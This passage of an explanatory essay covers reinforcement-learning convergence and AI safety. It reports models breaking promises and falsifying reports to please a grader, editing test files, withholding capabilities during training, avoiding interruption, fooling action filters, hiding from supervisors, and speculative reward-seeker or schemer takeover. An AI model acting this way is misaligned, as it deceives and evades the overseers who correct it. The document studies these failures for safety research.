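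A simple case shows why the number of tasks matters. Hold S at 0.9, start D at 0.1, and ask how common reward-seeking has become by the time D reaches 0.9 and the advantage is gone. Suppose that there are n similar tasks, that the habit of thinking about reward carries over completely from one to another, and that direct skill doesn't carry over at all. Each task then pushes p up, so its log-odds change n times as fast. If x is the log-odds of p, dividing one rate by the other and integrating gives

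increase in (x − e⁻ˣ) ≈ 10.6 × n.

With one task, reward-seeking that starts in 1% of attempts rises only to 1.1% before direct skill catches up. With ten tasks, it rises to more than half of attempts. With twenty, it reaches half while the direct skills are still at 20%, and those skills get little practice afterward. If reward-seeking starts in only 0.1% of attempts, it takes about 95 tasks to reach half, so a starting rate ten times lower requires about ten times as many tasks. *Physics of RL* finds a similar trade-off in its simulations, where the boundary between the two outcomes is nearly straight on log-log axes.

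The prediction depends on what carries over between tasks. If direct skill carried over just as well as the habit of thinking about reward, the share would rise from 1% to 1.1% in the simple case, regardless of the number of tasks. In simulations with differing tasks, *Physics of RL* found that more variety led to more reward-seeking if reward-seeking helped on average and carried over no worse than direct skill. Nobody has established that either condition holds in real training. One reader pointed out that arithmetic is also useful across many tasks, but using it is not a sign of wanting reward.

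S must also exceed D on average, or at least improve fast enough to overtake it. Thinking about the grader may add little when the reward matches what the task plainly asks for. It should help most when the reward departs from the apparent task in ways an agent can guess. A misspecified reward could then do harm beyond its own task, by strengthening a habit of thinking about the grader that carries over to tasks with good rewards.

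Other assumptions are simplifications. Real reasoning comes in more than two types, and skill at a task probably also helps an agent that is thinking about the grader. *Physics of RL* says that accounting for this help would make reward-seeking more likely to win. Another reader argued for the opposite correction, since training may not develop thinking about reward if it only works when the agent already has direct skill and it has some disadvantage. The post proposes measuring these quantities in small language models, where experimenters could set the size of the advantage and vary the number of tasks.

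### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Language models sometimes write about wanting a high score. *Physics of RL* cites cases that emerged without prompting in a September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. Turner points out that a model which writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might be using "reward" as shorthand for doing well, imitating text about AIs, pursuing reward for some further purpose, or valuing it for its own sake. A model can also act on a belief about its grader without writing that belief down.

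In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what a model believed about its grader and observed whether its behaviour changed too. They tested four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

To implant a belief, they trained a checkpoint further on thousands of invented documents, such as company memos, news articles and academic papers. In one version, the documents said that OpenAI's grader rewards one style of code and that users prefer the opposite style. In another version, the preferences were reversed. The documents never showed an AI acting on this information, so the model couldn't simply copy the behaviour. The measure is

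gap = (how often the model uses a style when the grader prefers it and users don't) − (how often it uses the style when users prefer it and the grader doesn't).

A model that always followed the grader would have a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that always followed users would have a gap of −100. The grader's and users' preferences must conflict because, in preliminary tests that implanted only one party's preference, models inferred that the other parties shared it. A model that wrote code in the grader's style might therefore have been trying to please the user.

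The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The gap between two parties changed comparatively little when neither was the grader. This counts against the idea that later checkpoints had merely become better at absorbing documents, because that should have affected every pair. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, and results were mixed on the other two.

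Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish a coding task. These are the rates at which it broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

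The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often in the 87% condition as before it read any documents. Its behaviour changed only when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. A model that wanted to finish the task at any cost would have broken its promise in both conditions, so this result is evidence that the grader's supposed preferences mattered in themselves. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

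Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the tendency. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that another group had trained on coding tasks until they learned to edit the test files. On short programming problems, the average gap in the grader's favour for one choice of style was 33 points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in its cheating version. For Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. The invented documents didn't mention editing test files, so the cheating models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit them.

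The method is still fragile. The researchers had to adjust the documents extensively before they got reliable results, so a gap of zero in a new model could just mean that the documents hadn't worked. To check the measure, they trained three models, one each to please the grader, the user and OpenAI's leadership. The measure identified the right target in most cases, but on three of the four tests the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model. The o3 results come from one training run and mostly short tasks. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the results don't establish how a released model would behave.

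Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of a grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. Anthropic, which makes both models, found that this mostly affected habits of style and presentation, and saw no egregious increase in bad behaviour. Awareness of a grader therefore need not mean that a model would do much to please it.

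### Gaming the task or wanting the reward

In December 2025, Turner argued that the cheating seen in language models doesn't contradict his 2022 claim. People have used "reward hacking" to mean both specification gaming and attempts to raise the reward signal for its own sake, and he thinks nearly all observed cases are specification gaming. A model that writes the expected answers into its code has found an unintended way to pass the tests, without necessarily pursuing the reward computed from the results. Turner considers the experiment by Denison and colleagues evidence for his view, because the models altered their reward function in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

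He now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022. He thinks models may learn from their training text that clever AIs seek reward and then act that way themselves, and that developers could easily produce a reward optimizer on purpose. But he still predicts that standard reinforcement learning won't produce one spontaneously. He says a published result would prove him wrong if it showed a system choosing more reward without the task done over the task done without more reward, more than 70% of the time and across diverse tasks. The behaviour must come from standard training, without instructions or demonstrations to maximise reward, and the system must also try to influence the reward signal itself.

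The o3 experiment doesn't meet this standard. The late checkpoint broke its promise in order to finish the task, so it never had to choose between the task and the reward, and it didn't tamper with the reward signal. The experiment does show that a model's beliefs about its grader can override what its developers want. That is enough to shift its behavior towards exploiting a flaw in the reward once it learns of one.

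Turner's standard is also stricter than the question about convergence requires. Suppose that the cleaning agent learns what the sensor rewards, goes straight to it and never tidies again. The agent has clearly chosen reward over the task, and it follows the optimal policy while the owner's house stays dirty. But the case might not count against Turner's prediction, because the agent has only exploited the sensor's flaw, without altering the sensor or the program that computes the reward.

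An agent that games its task without caring about reward could be just as dangerous. A reader of *Physics of RL* imagined an agent whose reward depends on a user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. One version seizes its reward signal and wipes out humanity to protect it. The other leaves the signal alone but forces the user to exercise forever on pain of death, and stops anyone from switching it off or changing its goals. The second agent wants the heartbeats and steps themselves rather than the reward. It resists correction for much the same reason as the first, since people might stop it from getting what it wants.

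Redwood Research applies much of its analysis of reward-seekers to AIs that pursue a rough sense of scoring well on the task. It expects less danger from an AI that has only learned specific tricks, such as copying expected answers into its code, because the tricks work only in familiar circumstances and the AI has no broader goal. A language model that edits a test file might have either disposition. One way to find out is to give it a task where its usual tricks fail but an unfamiliar kind of cheating would succeed, and see whether it looks for a new way to cheat.

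## Is an agent that falls short of the optimum safer?

One cleaning agent can fall short of the optimum by bumping into furniture and leaving rooms half done. Another can fall short by doing something else very well, such as clearing everything off the floors, including the owner's papers. Both may miss the best possible return by the same amount. More training would probably fix the first agent, but the second may already have finished training with a nearly perfect score.

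How much harm either one does depends on the reward as well. In this table, "converged" means optimal in every situation the agent could meet:

| | Converged | Fell short |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward adequate** | Keeps any house tidy. Likely failure: small losses where the reward is slightly off. | Knocks over a lamp, or throws out the owner's papers. Likely failure: accidents, or competent pursuit of an unintended goal. |
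| **Reward badly wrong** | Parks at the faulty sensor. Likely failure: full exploitation of the error, and resistance to correction if that pays. | Tidies because it never found the sensor, or reaches the sensor by a detour. Likely failure: the same exploitation, later or less efficiently. |

An agent that falls short of the optimum gains its owner almost nothing when the reward is adequate. If the reward is badly wrong, falling short may help, but only one of the two agents in the bottom right cell of the table is useful, and the other is worthless. Designers often can't tell whether their reward is adequate or badly wrong. The sensor's reward, for example, was accurate on 9,999 of 10,000 sampled steps.

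### Competent at the wrong thing

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a formal way to separate incompetence from a wrong goal. They observe an agent's runs in situations unlike its training and compare two explanations. In one, the agent is pursuing some reward R. In the other, it is following an arbitrary policy d that aims at nothing:

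probability of the run if it has a goal = Σ P(R) × P(run | R)

probability of the run if it has none = Σ P(d) × P(run | d)

A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little of the intended reward in the new situations and its runs there are, on average, more probable under the first explanation. Whether a policy meets this definition depends on the priors P(R) and P(d), and on a model of how an agent with a given goal would act. Langosco and colleagues calculate these quantities only for a small grid world.

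"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" argues that a wrong goal is more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent with a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, while incompetence causes only accidents. An incompetent agent could still cause a terrible accident at a chemical plant, but it wouldn't be trying to cause one or to get around the people who want to prevent it.

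Their best-known experiment uses the game CoinRun. The agent has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a few. In levels with a misplaced coin, agents from several training runs still dodged the enemies but ran past the coin to the end of the level. They did pick up slightly more coins than a policy that couldn't see coins.

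Further tests suggested that the agent had learned to move right, not to look for the wall at the end of the level. Its network also included a critic, which predicts future reward and helps train the part that chooses actions. The critic had learned a different proxy, based on location, so even in a simple video game an agent may not learn a single goal.

Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Randomising just 2% of levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour when the coin was elsewhere, and randomising more helped further. An agent that always ran safely to the end would have missed at most 10 points in 2% of training levels, or 0.2 points out of 10 on average. A developer who stopped training within 2% of the maximum could therefore have ended up with an agent that ignored coins. The geometry described by Karwowski and colleagues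 was a reason to distrust the final gains in reward before the optimum, but here the reward is correct, and only those gains distinguish an agent that seeks the coin from one that just runs to the end.

In another game, an agent with a correct reward still learned to overvalue a means to its goal. It collected keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening the chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth picking up. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely gathered every key before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward.

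Later work confirmed the basic result and found ways to avoid it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that if coins appeared anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the training levels, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) kept the coin at the right-hand end throughout training, then let an agent called ACE continue learning, without reward information, in levels where the coin was elsewhere. It reports that ACE generalised to the correct goal. The amount of variety needed depends on the task. In a maze where the agent had to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large region in training before the agent stopped using the upper right corner as a guide.

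These results come from small networks playing simple games, so they don't establish how often a modern language model learns the wrong goal. But the same gap between what a model can do and what it does also appeared in the language model that could answer Alice's questions but stopped doing so after training on Bob's.

### What optimality everywhere would rule out

An agent that is optimal in every situation can't misgeneralise, and its designers can work out its faults from the reward. This is the best argument for convergence, but it requires more than being close to optimal on the training levels, as the CoinRun agents were.

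The argument also assumes that somebody has defined the reward for every situation. In a second maze experiment, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. At test time, it usually chose a yellow gem over a red line (89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way). Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designers wanted lines or yellow things, and training gave the agent no way to tell. Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that such uncertainty is inevitable in general settings, and that designers can't remove it by finding a "universally correct" reward in advance. On that view, an agent should detect when a situation is unfamiliar and act cautiously, whatever its reward implies.

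An agent may even fall short of the optimum deliberately. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers agents that withhold capabilities during training to avoid updates they don't want. A failure to converge can therefore be a symptom of misalignment.

### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

Some safety researchers have tried to prove that an agent will converge, because they want to know which policy it will end up with. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or do the more valuable job of carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot gets no reward for an interrupted trip, so it has a reason to stay indoors even though its designers want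 the outdoor work done. Another agent might learn to disable its off button.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy, not as part of the environment the agent is learning about. An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy approaches the one that would be optimal without any further interruptions, however often people have interrupted it so far.

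An agent that takes interruptions into account can behave very differently. In the example used for the proof, the discount factor is 0.5. The agent can stay where it is and earn 0.9 per step, or move to a second state and earn 1 per step. People can interrupt it only in the second state, and an interrupted step there earns nothing. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If interruptions in the second state succeed at least half the time, moving is worth at most

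1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.75.

The policy that earns the most under interruptions is therefore to stay put, where no one can interrupt it.

Q-learning avoids this because its update uses the value of the best next action, whatever a person forces the agent to do. Sarsa learns from the forced actions, which lower its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong prove that it is not safely interruptible, but a small change to its update fixes this by using an action drawn from the agent's own policy in place of the forced one.

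The guarantee holds only in the limit, and it requires the agent to keep trying every action. If people always stopped the agent at the edge of a cliff, it would never learn what to do there by itself. The button must therefore be designed to fail some of the time. In one schedule, after n visits to a state, the probability that the agent explores and the probability that a button press fails are both proportional to 1/√n, so the chance that both happen is proportional to 1/n. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the agent still tries everything infinitely often, although the button eventually works almost every time. An agent that stops learning early may still be biased by its past interruptions.

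This result is compatible with the theorems about optimal policies avoiding shutdown. In those theorems, being off is a state of the environment, so an optimal policy takes it into account. A safely interruptible agent learns the policy that would be optimal in a world without interruptions, and gives up some reward in the real one. Orseau and Armstrong were trying to prevent convergence to the policy that collects the most reward in the real world.

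*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to any rule that changes an agent's actions, such as a filter that blocks dangerous ones. An algorithm that searches directly for the policy with the highest observed reward converges to the policy that is optimal given the filter. This gives it an incentive to hide from its supervisors, disable an off switch or make its policy look acceptable to an overseer. The paper cites an experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a filter. Algorithms like Q-learning, which solve the problem as if no filter existed, have no such incentive. For the same reason, they take no care to avoid damaging themselves, since damage also changes which actions they can carry out.

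Safe interruptibility covers only part of the problem. An agent that is indifferent to its off button has no reason to keep the button working, and it might drive over the button if that were the shortest way to the boxes. Orseau and Armstrong also assume a correct reward. If the reward were faulty, a safely interruptible cleaning agent would still head for the sensor each time, though it wouldn't learn to avoid the person who carries it back. They also left open whether designers could easily make policy-search methods safely interruptible. These include the policy gradient methods used to train language models.

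### Regret bounds as a safety aim

Vanessa Kosoy has a more ambitious aim, a general mathematical theory of agents that researchers could use to prove that a particular design is aligned. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023), an agent counts as having learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact. A proof of convergence therefore shows what an agent can learn and how quickly. If designers expect an AI to learn human values, they need to know that it has enough information to do so in a practical amount of time. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* calls this approach "desiderata-first" because researchers state precise criteria that would make an algorithm safe, then look for algorithms that provably meet them.

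The usual criterion is a regret bound, a limit on how much reward the agent loses over a given time compared with the best policy for its actual environment. For example, suppose an agent's total regret over T steps is at most 10√T. After 10,000 steps it has lost at most 1,000 points, or 0.1 per step. After a million steps it has lost at most 10,000, or 0.01 per step. The average loss is at most 10/√T, so the designers know it approaches zero at least that fast.

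Kosoy describes several obstacles to proving such bounds for realistic agents. One is traps, which make full exploration fatal. Suppose that in one possible world, action A leads permanently to a good state and action B permanently to a bad one, while in another world the outcomes are reversed. No algorithm can guarantee low regret in both, because the agent has to choose without knowing which world it is in. Passwords cause a milder difficulty. A password of 20 binary digits contains very little information, but an agent that can only guess needs about half a million attempts on average, so a bound can't depend only on how much there is to learn. The real world is also more complicated than any hypothesis an agent could compute with, a case that researchers understand much less well for reinforcement learning.

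A commenter on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* claimed that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have regret that vanishes in the limit, on average over some natural range of environments. The commenter claimed that this also holds for deep networks, though nobody yet knows how to describe the range or how fast the regret vanishes. The choice of range matters a lot for safety. For example, the CoinRun agent had little regret on levels with the coin at the end, but its designers cared about a wider range of levels.

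A regret bound is also only as good as the reward it refers to. If the cleaning agent's reward is the sensor's reading, a regret bound would amount to a proof that the agent will sit in front of the sensor. Kosoy treats this as a separate problem. Standard theory defines reward in terms of what the agent observes, while people care about things they don't observe directly, such as how many people suffer from malaria. Her proposed solution includes a hypothetical protocol that would learn the user's values and act on them. In this programme, convergence is desirable because the agent would converge to what the user wants. Kosoy wrote in 2023 that most of the work remained.

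### Reward-seekers and schemers

A reward-seeker stays close to the optimum even in new situations, while a schemer may end up far from it once it no longer needs to please anyone. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers the reward-seeker notably safer. Developers can give it most of what it wants with few resources. Each running copy wants reward for its own episode, so it would readily report another copy's misbehaviour. It can't wait years for an opportunity, so developers will probably catch it cheating early. They can also redirect it more easily than an agent that wants something else, since it mainly has to learn what now earns reward, and that takes little training.

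A reward-seeker could still contribute to a catastrophe. It does good work only where somebody might check, and safety research is harder to check than capabilities research, where benchmarks can measure progress. Developers who relied on such a system could become overconfident in their safety plans while their models rapidly became more capable. An outsider could also easily bribe an agent that takes little to satisfy. The agent's aims might change during use, for instance if one copy adopted an ambitious goal and passed it to others through shared memory. Eventually, a vastly superhuman reward-seeker would probably take control to secure its reward.

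Redwood Research calls this analysis inherently speculative. If it is right, distance from the optimum is a particularly poor measure of danger among capable agents, because the schemer is more dangerous despite being further from the optimum. This ranking applies while people can still check an agent's work and stop it. The ranking would matter less for an agent that nobody could stop, since both kinds of agent could disempower people.

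### Hacks learned and hacks never rewarded

Exploiting a flawed reward may do damage outside the task where the flaw occurs. In their survey, Wang and colleagues describe evidence that a model trained on apparently harmless shortcuts can learn a more general strategy of treating the evaluator as separate from the task and trying to satisfy the evaluator. They write that the model can escalate to hiding its intentions or pretending to be aligned, and that such behaviour can survive later safety training. They present this as a possibility that recent experiments support, but don't say how often ordinary training leads to it.

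If exploits generalise in this way, a developer has a reason to stop training before the model learns any. Training it to earn the last few points of reward on a flawed coding task might make it less honest elsewhere. But the developer can't tell whether the model has already learned an exploit from how far its reward is below the maximum. A model that earns 60% of the available reward may have earned some of it by cheating on the few tasks where cheating was easy, while one that earns 95% may have solved nearly everything honestly.

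A model can also become more inclined to hack even when training never rewards a hack. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini coding problems along with their test cases, one of which was wrong, so the model could pass every test only by writing a special case for the wrong one. They first told it to pass the tests even if that meant writing the special case, and it cheated in 28% of its answers. They then kept only 146 honest answers, which they checked with a second model and by hand.

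When they trained the model on these examples with the original instruction in the prompts, it cheated less afterwards. When they removed the instruction from the training prompts, the model cheated significantly more than before training on new problems of the same kind, even though every answer it had trained on was honest.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the answers. The model mentioned the tests in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and identified a test as wrong in 20%. In one example, the task was to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test wrongly gave 20 as the answer for 10, 20 and 0. The model noticed the error, considered adding a condition to get around it, and then wrote the correct program. Training on such an example reinforces both the correct program and the thought of cheating. Without the instruction in the prompt, the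 model learns to think of cheating on its own.

Turner sees this as support for his view that reward strengthens the computations that lead to it. Another reader pointed out that training favours whatever makes the same words more likely next time, which need not be the computation that originally produced them. Several readers suggested training on the programs without the reasoning, which would test the explanation more directly. Azarbal and colleagues agreed that this would be valuable.

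The effect also depended on how much the model cheated to begin with. The same examples made GPT-4o cheat more but made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started with high rates of cheating, cheat less. In every model, removing the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it. A policy that was fully optimal for accurate labels would never cheat, and one reader expected that much longer training on honest answers would eventually reduce cheating in all of the models. If so, cheating increased in GPT-4o-mini because training stopped too early.

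The experiment covered one kind of coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and it trained models to imitate selected answers instead of using reinforcement learning. Azarbal and colleagues say that this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. But the experiment does show that a flawless training set doesn't guarantee a model inclined to do the task honestly.

The same mechanism suggests a remedy. In later work by Azarbal, the model writes answers under prompts that discourage misbehaviour, and training reinforces those answers under prompts that are more tolerant of it. The model learns to behave well even when the prompt would excuse bad behaviour. Redwood Research recommends a related technique, inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that an exploit is acceptable, so that using it doesn't teach the model to disobey. Both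 techniques change what a model learns from an answer without changing the answer's reward, so two models could finish equally close to the optimum on the training tasks but differ in how often they cheat afterwards.

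## Can developers stop short of the optimum on purpose?

A developer can stop training early, either when a second measure of quality stops improving or at a point set by a rule like the one Karwowski and colleagues derived from the angle between two rewards. More commonly, developers change the objective so that even a fully converged agent stays some distance from the policy with the highest reward.

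### A penalty that moves the optimum

Developers who train a language model on human feedback usually start from a model that already behaves acceptably, called the reference policy, and penalise the new model for moving away from it. In the standard form that Wang and colleagues describe, training maximises

average reward − b × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy being trained, π₀ is the reference policy, and b is the weight of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses y sampled from π.

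The best policy for this objective has a simple formula, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives. Take a single prompt. If we raise the probability of response y slightly, the objective changes at the rate

R(y) − b × (log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1)

where R(y) is the reward. At the optimum this rate must be the same for every response, since otherwise moving a little probability from one response to another would raise the total. Setting the rate equal to a constant and rearranging gives

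log π(y) = log π₀(y) + R(y)/b + constant

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/b)

The penalised optimum multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward. Suppose the reference model cheats once in a thousand attempts, and cheating earns 1 more unit of reward than an honest answer. The penalised optimum then multiplies the odds of cheating by e^(1/b), so the model cheats 0.3% of the time with b = 1, 13% with b = 0.2, and 96% with b = 0.1. As b approaches zero, the penalised optimum approaches the ordinary reward-optimal policy, except that a response the reference model would never give still has zero probability.

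With a KL penalty, the optimum is a fixed compromise between the reference policy and the reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) proves that maximising the penalised reward is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from this optimum, so longer training brings the model closer to the compromise rather than to the maximum reward. A developer who trusts the compromise should therefore want training to converge. Whether it deserves trust depends on the penalty weight b, the errors in the reward, and the reference policy.

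### When rare errors are huge

The penalty depends on how much probability moves, so moving a little probability onto a response with an enormous reward can raise the average reward while adding little penalty. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as true quality plus an error and ask how often the reference model's responses have very large errors. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

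For example, suppose that under the reference policy the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. The new policy makes those responses more likely, giving them with probability 10/t, and otherwise behaves as before. This raises the average proxy reward by at least 10 whatever the value of t, but the KL cost falls as t grows. If the chance is e⁻ᵗ instead, which is light-tailed, the same trick never gets cheap:

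| Errors above | How often the new policy gives such responses | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the last row, the new policy does what the reference policy would have done 99.999% of the time. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, some policy can reach any given proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If true quality is light-tailed, its average must stay close to the reference policy's when that divergence is small. The developer therefore sees a very high score but has nearly the same model they started with. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for this, because the loss is a wasted training run unless the rare responses are themselves dangerous.

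If the proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. This can fail when the errors aren't independent. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, true quality follows a bell curve, and the proxy makes errors only on responses within one standard deviation of average quality. Nearly all of the very highest scores then go to these mediocre responses, because large errors are much more common than outstanding quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some kind of dependence explains the declines that Gao and colleagues measured.

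They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 texts written by a chat model roughly followed a bell curve. A search for text with extreme scores found nothing worth exploiting. Producing the best result 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, so it can't rule out heavy tails. Even where heavy tails exist, the model has to produce the extreme responses during training before they can be reinforced.

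Developers can remove the problem by capping the reward, but a cap can introduce another error. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to avoid huge losses. A cap also doesn't prevent ordinary cheating, since the model that cheated 96% of the time did so for a single extra point.

### What the reference policy has not ruled out

A KL penalty keeps behaviour unlikely if it is unlikely under the reference policy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why the penalty is a weaker safeguard when the reference policy is an imitation of people than it would be if the reference were the people themselves. Suppose people never disable a monitor, but the imitation gives this a probability of 1 in 1,000 because it has seen too little to be sure. The imitation still predicts people almost perfectly, with a KL divergence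 of 0.001. A new policy that disables the monitor 1 time in 1,000 has a divergence of zero from the imitation but an infinite divergence from the people.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of human behaviour and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Each explanation has a rival that predicts the same behaviour until some event that has never happened, and reward-maximising behaviour afterwards. The rival's program is only slightly longer, and no data can count against it before the event. If the extra code takes 20 bits, the imitator must give the rivals about a millionth as much weight as the originals. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then maximise reward for the rest of its life, with a total KL divergence from the imitator of only about 14 nats.

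More data hardly helps, because the imitator learns what people do in situations it has seen, but new situations keep arising. The complexity of the simplest one still to come increases extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

One experiment tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model, because no real model is an ideal imitator. An agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, Mixtral wrote the student's, and the reward measured how positive the student sounded. The agent started as Mixtral and had a fixed limit on its total KL divergence from the original model over the conversation. With a limit of 20, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies were scored as neutral, 0.5 out of 1. Nearly all the divergence came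 at the beginning, because once a conversation has gone silent, Mixtral predicts more silence. With a limit of 10, the agent did the same less reliably.

GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the original model's conversations to the budget-10 agent's 85% of the time. A budget of 10 is enough to make a pattern about 22,000 times as likely. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who responds to every remark with silence, so the agent had probably diverged further from human behavior than from the model of it. They advise developers to monitor the total divergence instead of the divergence per word, since a long conversation gives the agent more room to act after the switch.

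The experiment shows that an optimiser can push a model into a simple pattern that people rarely follow, with only a small penalty. But a silent teacher is very different from an agent that seizes control of its reward, and the experiment didn't test whether near-optimal behaviour is simple enough for the theorem to matter.

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible explanations of human behaviour assigns to it. Where the explanations disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If people never do something and the correct explanation is still among the plausible ones, the agent never does it either. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation to this imitator, and Cohen and colleagues accept that staying close to human behaviour could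 limit how far the agent surpasses people.

### Choosing at random from the best

Under a KL penalty, a large enough reward can make almost any response likely. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, from 2016, prevents this by ignoring how large the reward is. It ranks the reference policy's possible actions by expected proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q, and picks from these at random in proportion to their reference probabilities.

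With q = 0.01, the quantilizer drops 99% of the reference policy's behaviour and makes the rest 100 times as likely. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely, so expected harm can't rise by more than that factor. If the reference policy causes an accident in 1 case in 10,000, the quantilizer causes one in at most 1 case in 100. It reaches that limit only if every accident-causing action scores in the top 1%. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the institute where Taylor worked, no other strategy does better within the same limit on harm.

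Choosing the best of n responses gives the same kind of protection. A response can be chosen only if the model generates it, and the chance that it appears in n attempts is at most n times the chance that it appears in one. Best-of-100 sampling therefore can't multiply the rate of any harmful response by more than 100, no matter how much too high its proxy score is.

The bound assumes that the reference policy is already safe enough. At q = 0.0001, an accident rate of 1 in 10,000 under that policy could become a certainty. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. If it comes from a model trained to imitate people, the problem with imitation returns, and the bound limits harm relative to the model's guesses about people.

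The risk also depends on whether the agent chooses between complete plans or between single steps. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual steps, and the reference policy takes each one 1% of the time, so a disaster happens once in a million runs. An agent that quantilizes over complete plans with q = 0.01 raises the probability to at most 1 in 10,000. If it quantilizes separately at every step, it may take each unusual step every time, which would make the disaster certain. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to problems with many steps and gives an efficient algorithm, but it relies on an assumption about the independence of costs.

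The bound also covers only harm that the proxy misses. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers proxies that can miss benefits too. People take many precautions that earn nothing on the proxy, such as checking that the gas is off, and a quantilizer may discard them. Carey proves that if the value missing from the proxy has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation guarantees anything. If the possible losses are limited but the possible benefits aren't, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full optimisation, not from a quantilizer.

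Quantilizing limits performance. If the results of the reference policy's actions follow a bell curve, the top 1% average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can't do better than that on average, even if some plan that people would almost never try is far superior. Carey compared quantilizers with imitation and ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks: a car stuck between two hills, a hopping robot and a pinball game. Each task had a flawed proxy reward, which in pinball was a score that players can raise forever by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Ordinary reinforcement learning gamed all three proxies, and the quantilizers did better on the true reward every time. However, a quantilizer clearly beat imitation only in the hopping task. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only task where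 the theory provides a guarantee.

Training a quantilizer is also difficult. Someone replying in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls it an open problem. For short answers, best-of-100 sampling is a workable substitute. The method is much harder to use for an agent that works for days, because someone would have to score a hundred complete plans before the agent carries any out.

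### Penalising the states a policy visits

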